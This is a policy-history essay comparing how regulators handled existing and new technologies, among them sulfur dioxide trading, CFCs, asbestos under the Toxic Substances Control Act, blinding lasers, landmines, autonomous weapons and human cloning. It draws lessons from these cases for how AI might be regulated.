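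By 1985, generating units that did not meet the 1971 limit for new plants emitted 83% of the sulfur dioxide from American power plants. Some of it came down as acid rain hundreds of miles away. Members of Congress from the West and Northeast proposed many bills to control these emissions, but for most of the decade none became law. According to *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998), the main obstacles were President Reagan, Senate leader Robert Byrd of West Virginia, and John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House committee and feared that any clean air bill would tighten the limits on cars.

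In 1990 Congress capped power plants' total sulfur dioxide emissions at about 9 million tons a year from 2000, roughly half the 1980 level. The 263 dirtiest units had to start cutting in 1995. Owners had to hand in one allowance for each ton their plants emitted, and they could trade allowances or save them for later years.

The government gave nearly all the allowances away, mostly according to past fuel use. In the early years, the basic formula was 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide for every million British thermal units of fuel a unit had burned in an average year between 1985 and 1987. A hypothetical unit that had burned 40 trillion British thermal units a year would get allowances for 100 million pounds, or 50,000 tons. If it emitted 4 pounds per million, it would emit 80,000 tons a year, and its owner would have to cut 30,000 tons or buy allowances from an owner who had cut more than required.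 If cutting a ton cost this owner $600 and another owner $200, the sale of a one-ton allowance for $400 would leave each of them $200 better off.

Free allowances were a form of compensation, which Congress expected to be worth about $5bn a year in total. Auctioning them would have raised money for the public, but the utilities and their customers' representatives would have fought it. This concession was better than an exemption because it did not have to increase pollution. Legislators wrote about 30 provisions favouring particular parties into the allocation rules for the years after 2000, then added a clause that scaled almost everything down to fit a fixed total. As a result, a senator who won more allowances for his state was taking them from other states.

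The allocation also avoided much of the new-source bias of the older rules. Owners kept their allowances even after closing a unit, so they didn't need to run an old boiler just to keep them. The allocation still favoured incumbents, because most plants built later had to buy their allowances.

Some concessions did allow more pollution. Extra allowances raised the limit to about 9.4 million tons a year until 2009, and bonuses for installing scrubbers in the 1990s, again to benefit high-sulfur mines, delayed reductions.

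Free permits alone do not explain why the opposition failed, though. Joskow and Schmalensee calculate that the states that produced and burned high-sulfur coal received fewer allowances than they would have under plausible simpler formulas. Byrd's amendment to give generous aid to miners who lost their jobs failed by one vote. The coalition against the law had weakened for other reasons. Employment in eastern coal mines fell from about 202,000 to 115,000 during the 1980s, George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as Senate leader, and George H. W. Bush had campaigned as an environmentalist. Schmalensee helped prepare the Bush administration's proposal, so he knew the negotiations from the inside but was not a neutral observer. The Senate passed the wider clean air bill 89–11 and the House 401–21.

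Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that emissions from power plants fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generated from coal rose by 25%. Nearly every plant complied because the fine was $2,000 a ton and monitors measured emissions continuously. Estimates of yearly benefits run from $59bn to $116bn, against costs of $0.5bn to $2bn. More than 95% of the benefits come from people breathing fewer fine particles, though it was concern about lakes and forests that got the law passed.

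A substitute, low-sulfur coal, also helped here. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to bring from Wyoming and Montana, which probably accounts for about a third of the early reductions. Just over half of the first 263 units complied mainly by changing or blending their coal.

The weakness of the deal was that Congress had fixed the cap in law, so EPA had no authority to lower it when evidence accumulated that fine particles were killing people. Congress did not pass President George W. Bush's proposal to lower the cap, and in 2008 a court struck down EPA's attempt to do so by regulation. A later rule set separate limits for each state, which left the national allowances with almost no buyers. Their price fell from above $1,200 a ton in 2005 to 56 cents in 2012. Pollution limits remained in force, but the market that had made them acceptable had collapsed. Companies that had saved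 allowances lost nearly all of the allowances' value and could not claim compensation, because allowances were not property under the 1990 law.

### CFCs: a ban that left the product on the shelf

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, and other companies replied that the theory was unproven.

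In 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Nobody had yet measured damage to the ozone layer, so visible harm cannot explain the ban. Cheap alternatives probably explain more of it. Manufacturers could switch to propellants such as butane, or sell pump sprays and roll-ons, so people could still buy deodorant and hairspray. Many consumers had already begun to avoid CFC sprays, and S. C. Johnson, which made household sprays, had stopped using CFCs in 1975.

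The same government failed to restrict the other uses. In 1980 EPA suggested limiting total CFC production, and producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the limit. There was no ready substitute for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. EPA did not adopt the limit, DuPont wound down its research on alternatives, and CFC use began to rise again.

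By 1986 the Alliance supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production. Its members had several reasons, which are hard to separate. In 1985 British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American companies feared that Congress would act alone and leave them at a disadvantage, especially since they had already lost the spray-can market while European competitors had not. DuPont also thought it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation made customers willing to pay for them. A company that can make the replacement can gain from restrictions on its existing product, provided its rivals face the same rule.

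The Montreal Protocol of 1987 froze CFC consumption in industrial countries at its 1986 level and required them to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years. DuPont's chief executive told senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In 1992 they brought the industrial countries' deadline forward to 1996.

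The treaty became stricter after governments adopted it, whereas much of the Clean Water Act's second stage fell behind schedule. One reason is that the treaty's negotiators had provided for regular scientific reviews and a way to tighten the limits. Another is that by 1990 the leading producers were investing in substitutes, which would sell better once CFCs were gone.

These concessions had drawbacks. The phase-out stopped production but let people keep existing equipment, so old refrigerators went on leaking CFCs for years, and smugglers supplied some of the owners who wanted refills. The United States divided the shrinking production quota among existing producers in proportion to their 1986 output. Scarcity raised the price, much as in Buchanan and Tullock's factory example, and Congress taxed CFCs from 1990 partly to recover the producers' windfall. Many of the substitutes turned out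 to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree on another phase-down in 2016.

If a regulator makes a company replace a risky AI model with a safer one that does the same job, users may hardly notice, as when manufacturers replaced the CFCs in spray cans. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would take away the product they want, so it would be closer to banning refrigerators before anybody had a substitute for CFCs.

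### What governments have since reversed

Recent repeals have mostly removed requirements that polluters had not yet had to meet. EPA first limited mercury and other toxic emissions from existing coal and oil plants in 2012. Owners spent billions of dollars on controls, and Oren reports that the plants' mercury emissions halved between 2004 and 2014. In 2024 the agency cut the limit on fine dust, which carries toxic metals, from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units. It also cut the mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, from 4.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion British thermal units.

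In February 2026 EPA repealed the 2024 changes, including a requirement to monitor the dust continuously. Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026) notes that the 2012 standards remain fully in force. The tighter limits would have applied from July 2027, but the president had already exempted most of the affected plants until July 2029.

Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, reports that 93% of the industry already met the dust limit, so compliance was not the main difficulty for that limit. EPA replied that the cost was still unreasonable when the remaining cancer risk was low. It estimated that the repeal would save companies $670m between 2028 and 2037 and raise the plants' mercury emissions by 23% in 2030, but it put no monetary value on the harm to health. The 2024 rule had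 been open to attack on cost because EPA had then estimated $790m in costs against $390m in health and climate benefits, without valuing the removal of mercury and toxic metals.

Owners had already bought the equipment to meet the 2012 limits, but not the 2024 ones. Repealing the 2012 limits would therefore have saved companies much less, and those that had invested would have seen slower competitors rewarded. This fits Ciccone's argument that people who have paid to adapt to a reform may vote to keep it.

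EPA also withdrew most of its 2024 carbon dioxide limits for power plants in September 2026. *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt* (Gopal, 2026) reports that environmental groups sued within days, and a coalition of states and cities followed on 1 October. *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal removed both the guidelines for existing coal plants and the carbon capture requirement for certain new gas plants. Both kinds of plant would have had until 2032 to install carbon capture, so neither had invested much in complying. The gas requirement was repealed even though it applied only to new plants. The long phase-in made both rules easier to adopt, but it also gave a new administration time to remove them.

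## The Toxic Substances Control Act: new chemicals reviewed, existing ones left on sale

Congress also treated new and existing industrial chemicals differently. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make or import a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand, and could go ahead if EPA did nothing in that time. The roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stayed on sale without review. To restrict one of them, EPA had to produce substantial evidence of an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, then choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately.

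The Toxic Substances Control Act is closer to AI regulation than the Clean Air Act is. A power plant is equipment that its owner runs at one site, whereas a chemical is a product that other companies buy and build into their own products, as they do with AI models. EPA also reviews new chemicals before sale, as regulators would review new models under an approval process. The act had a rule roughly equivalent to the Clean Air Act's modification trigger. EPA could designate a "significant new use" of an existing chemical, and companies then had to notify the agency before using the chemical that way. But EPA had to write a separate rule for each chemical and name the new use in advance, while the Clean Air Act's trigger applied to every old plant automatically.

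If EPA knew too little about a new chemical and thought it might be dangerous, it could keep the chemical off the market until the company supplied tests, so the delay cost the company money. But people went on using existing chemicals that EPA knew too little about. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out in 2009 that the Act generally left EPA, not the producers, to gather information on the roughly 80,000 chemicals then on the market.

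Between 1976 and 2016, EPA used the Act to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs (which Congress had told it to ban), CFCs in spray cans, dioxin in certain wastes, hexavalent chromium in some cooling towers, and asbestos. By 2005 companies had sent EPA about 32,000 notices of new chemicals, and several thousand more followed before 2016. EPA had taken some action on more than 3,500 of the first 32,000, or about one in nine. The difference is large, but this comparison exaggerates it, because the actions on new chemicals included cases in which a company withdrew its notice, while the five restrictions were all formal regulations.

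### Asbestos: the 1989 ban and its defeat

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat, and breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. The rule set the ban to begin in 1990 for flooring, roofing felt, clothing and any new uses, in 1993 for most brakes, and in 1996 for replacement brakes, pipes and shingles. EPA expected the ban to cost $450m to $800m and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money.

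Asbestos companies and their trade associations sued, with support from the governments of Canada and Quebec. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the ban. The judges' main objection was that EPA had not shown the ban to be the "least burdensome" adequate restriction, as the Act required. The Act listed possible restrictions in order, from a total ban down to milder measures such as warning labels. The judges held that EPA had to start with the mildest, calculate its costs and benefits, and show that it was inadequate before considering a stricter one. EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation.

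EPA's figures also hurt its case. It estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128m to $227m, or $43m to $76m per life. But it counted only the lives saved in the first thirteen years, although asbestos diseases often take decades to develop. The judges thought this unreasonably short, since a 20-year-old worker would still be at risk more than thirty years after the period ended. They would not let EPA use the uncounted lives to justify the expense.

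Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA hoped to prevent. Almost all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the judges thought a ban on asbestos in new vehicles looked reasonable, though EPA still had to rule out milder measures. Older cars were harder because engineers had designed their brakes around asbestos, an example of the interdependence that Collingridge described. A study commissioned by EPA found that safe replacements might not be available soon, and EPA had not estimated how many people might die in crashes if the new linings worked less well. EPA had also declined to compare the cancer risks of asbestos with those of substitutes such as PVC pipe.

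The companies also challenged the ban on future uses. They argued that EPA could not weigh the costs and benefits of banning "unknown, uninvented products". The same objection applies to almost any rule on future capabilities. The judges saw some merit in the objection but upheld EPA's power because the Act covered substances that "will present" a risk as well as those that already did. They also let EPA ban products that had disappeared from the American market. The next month they clarified that this covered only products that nobody was making, importing or processing when EPA issued the rule in July 1989, so a product that a company dropped afterward because of the ban could return.

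According to EPA's *Since asbestos was banned, do I need to be worried about products*, only the bans on flooring felt, a few kinds of paper product and any new uses survived. That one lawsuit overturned the ban on most current uses but not the ban on new ones is fairly direct evidence that rules on future products are easier to defend in court. But the ban on new uses probably prevented little, because manufacturers were already moving away from asbestos and lawsuits by sick workers gave them another reason to.

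Rothschild (2024) writes that after 1991 EPA stopped using the Act to prohibit chemicals. That remained true until Congress amended the law.

### Why industry accepted reform in 2016

The asbestos defeat was one reason Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, according to Roll Call's *EPA finalizes ban on all remaining uses and importation of asbestos* (2024). Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, describe a broader concern that EPA lacked the authority to obtain information and regulate dangerous chemicals. The amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement and made EPA review existing chemicals on a schedule. EPA could no longer consider cost when deciding whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, but it still had to do so when choosing how to address that risk. The House passed the final bill 403–12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote.

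Chemical companies supported the reform because several states had begun restricting chemicals themselves and some retailers were dropping products that worried their customers. The companies accepted a stronger EPA and limits on products they were already selling. In return, they got a degree of federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override some stricter state limits. States could no longer restrict a chemical in most of the ways EPA had already considered, and they often had to wait while EPA studied it. Restrictions that states had adopted before late April 2016 stayed in force.

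### What has happened to existing chemicals since

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for both existing and new chemicals. In 2019 the agency barred companies from resuming discontinued uses of asbestos until it had evaluated them. According to EPA, those uses had been legal and could have returned at any time. The agency took five more years to ban ongoing uses.

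The 2024 rule covers chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported. It bans chrysotile in the equipment some plants use to make chlorine, and in gaskets and replacement brakes, with phase-out periods of months to years. Chemical industry associations sued because they thought the rule went too far, as did a steelworkers' union and public health groups that thought it protected too little. EPA considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but abandoned the idea that July (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*).

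On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) for lack of standing, which requires a party to show that the rule harms it. Olin, a company that the ban regulated directly, had withdrawn in May, and the remaining industry associations had not proved which companies belonged to them. The ban is therefore in force, thirty-five years after the first one failed, though it does not address the asbestos already in buildings. The judges did not decide whether EPA had justified the ban.

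A court did decide the merits of another 2024 rule, on the solvent methylene chloride, and EPA lost. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the rule banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, explains that the judges found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by the substantial evidence the Act requires. The 2016 reform had made EPA's task easier by no longer requiring it to compare a rule with every milder measure, but the agency still had to prove its case against a product already in use.

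### Stricter review of new chemicals, and the opposition to it

The reform also tightened the review of new chemicals. According to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), EPA must now make a formal decision about each chemical's risk before anyone can manufacture it, so a company can no longer start just because the agency has not responded. Manufacturing Dive reports that 16 of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed for its audit said delays had affected their business.

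By 2026 the review of new chemicals had become a main target of lobbying. Borst's *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (2026) reports that a House draft would speed up approvals and narrow restrictions on existing chemicals. The Senate's draft concentrated on new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported changes to both parts of the law. Among opponents, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates warned that a weaker Act would endanger children, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

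The industry had an opportunity because EPA needed Congress to renew its authority to charge companies fees for the reviews. But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes.

The industry mainly argues that the review keeps better chemicals off the market. Witnesses told a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee hearing (2026) that Europe and Asia approved some specialised chemicals in under three months and that companies were not sending their most advanced materials to the United States. In theory, new-source bias could do harm here too, because an old solvent stays on sale while a safer replacement waits for approval. But the testimony came from supporters of looser rules, and GAO's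 interviews found that delays were common without establishing that the delayed chemicals were safer.

Europe offers better evidence on innovation. From 1981 European law required companies to test new chemicals before selling more than small amounts, while leaving about 100,000 existing ones largely alone. About 2,700 new chemicals reached the European market over the next twenty years, compared with about 20,000 that entered American commerce between 1979 and 2005, when EPA required no tests in advance. The two figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the European one left out most polymers, but the European Commission concluded in 2001 that the rules had held back innovation. From 2007 the European Union also required safety data on existing chemicals, which reduced the advantage of staying with an old product. Nobody knows how many of the chemicals that were never introduced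 would have been safer than the ones they might have replaced.

### Was it easier, or only weaker?

The 1976 Act could support the claim that it is easier to regulate new products than existing ones. EPA reviewed tens of thousands of new chemicals while it struggled to restrict a handful of old ones. But for forty years the review required little more of companies than a notice and a short wait, which they had much less reason to fight than a ban. Most notices contained no health tests, so EPA's scientists often had to estimate a chemical's toxicity from others with a similar structure.

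Review of new chemicals also seems to have been more contentious when it was stricter. Both chambers of Congress passed chemical bills in the early 1970s but could not agree on a final version, partly because they disagreed over how closely EPA should screen new chemicals before production. Opposition grew again after 2016, when companies needed a decision from EPA before they could start production. Chemical companies, like AI developers, expected to sell the next generation of products themselves.

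The old law's weakness does not fully explain why EPA had more success with new chemicals than with existing ones. Even under that law, EPA acted on about one new chemical in nine, often with little data, because a company could not sell the chemical while EPA held it back. With asbestos, EPA had ten years and more than 100 studies and still lost in court, and the product stayed on sale while the agency tried to prove its case. If lawmakers want similar leverage over AI, requiring developers to wait for a decision before releasing a model may matter more than applying a rule only to future models. Companies have fought that requirement hardest.

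## Bans adopted before use: blinding lasers and human cloning

When a court threw out most of EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, it let the agency keep its ban on uses not yet invented. Advance bans on weapons and medical procedures cover only future uses, so they have no existing products to exempt. Such bans are rare. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) treats rules that precede wide adoption as the exception and cites blinding lasers as an important example of one that worked.

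### The blinding-laser protocol

A powerful laser can destroy parts of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995). For the next two decades the idea met more indifference than opposition. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who worked for a ban, describes this period in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, and the few that were interested in having them got the resolution watered down.

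The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Participants studied whether armies were likely to get the weapons, what a laser does to an eye, and how badly blindness affects a soldier compared with other wounds. Some governments had argued that being blinded was better than being killed. Most participants in the last meeting wanted a treaty, but they needed a conference that could adopt one.

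In 1993 France asked for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The review was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and it left room for a new protocol on other weapons only because of persistent Swedish pressure. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers and only the United States openly opposed one. CCW decisions need consensus, so American opposition alone could block the ban.

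The United States also had the most to give up. In May 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes for laser weapons that could blind people. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which was fitted to an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 for $275m, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), and signed the first production contract on 31 August. That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco had advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the laser's main uses.

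Doswald-Beck writes that this news looked discouraging for the campaign but helped it, because governments could no longer dismiss the weapons as decades away. Collingridge's dilemma was milder than usual here, because the evidence came while only a handful of officers and contractors had much to lose from a ban.

American policy changed within months. Senator Patrick Leahy and two members of the House pressed the administration, and in July 51 members of Congress signed a letter to Defense Secretary William Perry. On 1 September, the day after the Army signed its contract, Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backed negotiations. The conference opened in Vienna later that month. On 12 October 1995 the Pentagon announced the end of the Laser Countermeasure System, and the next day the conference adopted the protocol.

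#### What the ban leaves out

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Negotiators disagreed about the word "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean that blinding had to be the weapon's only purpose, while the Americans said blinding could be one purpose among several. The International Committee of the Red Cross persuaded the negotiators to write the second meaning into the text, so a laser designed to blind is banned even if it also has other purposes.

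Other gaps remained. The protocol exempts blindness caused incidentally by the lasers armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, or by lasers aimed at optical equipment. A laser aimed at a pair of binoculars passes through them without damaging them and into the eyes of the person holding them. Doswald-Beck thought nobody could honestly call that incidental, but the campaigners Arkin describes feared the exemption would make the ban nearly useless.

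The protocol does not forbid countries from developing, making or storing blinding lasers. Ten governments wanted to ban production, but four objected, partly because a ban would need intrusive inspections and there was no time to negotiate them. Laser weapons that only dazzle and laser weapons that kill both remain legal.

The protocol came into force in July 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it, including the United States in 2009. Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) stated that no party had ever violated the protocol and no state had used a blinding laser in war. Human Rights Watch, in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), suspected that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding weapons but was turning others into dazzlers. In 2018 the US government complained that lasers from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly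 injured the eyes of two American pilots, which China denied. Without inspections, we know much less about what armies keep in storage than about what they have used.

### Landmines in the same forum

Landmines were a far more pressing issue for the delegates than blinding lasers. Mines were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, and public anger about them was the reason for the conference. But most armies had them, and the Vienna talks on mines ended in deadlock.

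The talks resumed in 1996 and produced restrictions that required armies to make their anti-personnel mines detectable and to keep mines that did not disarm themselves inside fenced and guarded areas. Countries that needed more time could delay some requirements for nine years. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) recommends learning from this compromise, but in 1996 many governments and campaigners considered it a failure.

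Canada then invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one outside the CCW, so that no single country could block it. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, transfer and storage of anti-personnel mines, and gives members four years to destroy their stocks. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and stayed out when it did not get one. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

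The Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines after they were already in use, and it is much stricter than the laser protocol. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. So governments can agree to give up a weapon they already own, even if the most powerful armies object, as long as the treaty doesn't need their consent. The drawback is that a member may border a country that kept its mines.

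In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had since destroyed more than a million mines, but its parliament voted 157–18 to withdraw. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Ukraine, where Russian forces had laid mines on a huge scale, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although under the treaty's terms a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

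No state has left the laser protocol, but it has never faced a comparable test, since none has seen a neighbour win battles with blinding lasers.

### Did armies want the lasers?

Sceptics argue that armies gave up blinding lasers simply because they did not need them, and that advance bans in general succeed only where few people want the technology. The best evidence from the time is a statement by Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400m on laser weapons without fully fielding one. It sent two types to the Gulf War and used neither.

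Crootof drew on her own historical study and another scholar's to list twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers had many of them. Their effects were well understood, dazzlers could often do the same job, and the ban still allowed other military lasers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) has a shorter list, which includes clear lines between permitted and forbidden weapons and a perceived horribleness that outweighs the weapon's military value.

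But parts of the American military did want the lasers. The Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all written requirements for small laser weapons by 1992, and the Army had just signed a production contract. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, an Army official who helped manage such programmes blamed the public stigma of laser weapons for the end of the rifle-mounted system, and insisted that the Army had never meant to use it against people. Human Rights Watch had read Perry's September statement as a careful attempt to protect that system, which was officially for use against optics. The Pentagon cancelled the system six weeks later, although the protocol would arguably have allowed it.

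A weapon can also be useful but not worth having if everyone gets it. The ICRC's experts expected blinding lasers to become cheap and spread, which would end an advanced army's lead within 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, says this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons.

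The simple version of the objection is too strong, because the campaign ended a programme that had a budget, a manufacturer and users who wanted it. I would not conclude much more than that. The programme was of low enough value that a defence secretary gave it up without much of a fight, and nothing in the episode suggests he would have given up guided missiles.

Two older advance bans faced a harder test because the weapons they covered later became practical. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas and, for five years, not to drop explosives from balloons. When the balloon ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were flying, and France, Germany and Russia refused to sign. In 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the wording of the gas ban did not cover, and both sides were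 soon firing gas shells.

### Autonomous weapons: an early start and no treaty

Landmines differed from blinding lasers in two ways: armies already had them and valued them more. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, help to separate the effects of these two differences. CCW members took up the issue in 2013, before any army had deployed such weapons widely. If acting early were enough to secure a ban, these talks should have produced one, as the laser talks did.

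Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could be banned before use, as blinding lasers had been. It conceded that lasers would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare" while autonomous weapons might transform it, but thought this made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that only one of the twelve features she considered, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She argued that these weapons were uniquely effective, especially where a person would be too slow or would not survive, and that violations of a ban would be hard to detect.

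The two sides disagreed about whether the weapons existed. Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof wrote that autonomous weapons were already in use. Autonomy comes in degrees, whereas a laser either blinds people permanently or doesn't. Armies have long had defensive guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, and any ban would have to distinguish these from the weapons that campaigners feared.

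Autonomous weapons already existed by the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Activists said armed drones had struck targets independently in a few conflict zones, though not on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

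Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia said existing law was enough.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of talks. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he was not neutral. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, the draft only called on states to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions were gone. A group of experts will work on the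 text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

Campaigners blame the consensus rule, but the same rule applied in 1995, when the only open opponent changed its mind within nine months. In 2026 neither Russia nor the United States had a comparable reason to change its position. The talks also aren't evidence that a ban would have passed if governments had moved faster, because the countries developing the weapons opposed a ban from early on.

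### Human cloning

Unlike weapons treaties, which depend on a few armies, a ban on a medical procedure depends on legislators and voters. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They put the cell's nucleus into an egg without one, grew the result into an embryo and implanted it in another sheep. Using this method to produce a human baby is called reproductive cloning. In research cloning, scientists create a human embryo the same way but never implant it, and after a few days they take cells from it to study disease or develop treatments.

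Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning. Most attempts to clone animals failed, often with deformities, and few people wanted to be cloned. Research cloning had more support because patients with Parkinson's disease, diabetes and spinal injuries hoped it would lead to treatments, and scientists and biotechnology companies wanted to do the work.

Britain dealt with reproductive and research cloning separately. In January 2001 Parliament allowed scientists to clone embryos for research under licence. On 15 November a court held that the law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, which meant that reproductive cloning was unregulated too. The government introduced a bill within a week, and it became law on 4 December. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The Act did not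 restrict research on cloned embryos, because the crime began at implantation.

The US House of Representatives drew the line earlier, at the creation of any cloned human embryo. Its 2001 bill would also have banned importing treatments made from one. Members voted 249–178 against an amendment to allow research cloning, then passed the bill 265–162. They passed a similar bill in 2003 by 241–155. Neither bill passed the Senate, where supporters of research cloning had enough votes to block them. The actor Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident, was among those who defended the research to senators.

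A narrower bill, which would have banned only reproductive cloning, also failed in 2007. The House voted on it under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and it lost 204–213. Opponents of embryo research would not support it because they thought it would implicitly allow scientists to create and destroy cloned embryos. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby, although some states have banned it.

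The same disagreement prevented a treaty. France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 to negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban research cloning too. In 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80–79 to postpone the issue. In 2005 the Assembly voted 84–34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning that it considered incompatible with human dignity. Britain voted against the declaration and continued its research.

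Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, even in countries without a ban, so the British law may have prevented very little. The American and UN failures are still informative, because hardly anyone defended reproductive cloning. Those bans failed because legislators and delegates tied it to cloning embryos for research, which did have defenders.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that a child will pass on. In April 2015, Chinese scientists reported the first edited human embryos, which they never intended to implant. That December, Congress added a clause to the annual budget law that forbids the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to acknowledge any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The agency must clear new treatments before companies test them on people, and the law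 treats these applications as never received, so a trial cannot legally begin.

Congress has renewed the clause every year since. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks. The clause disrupted almost no company's plans, and legislators never had to vote on it separately from the rest of the budget.

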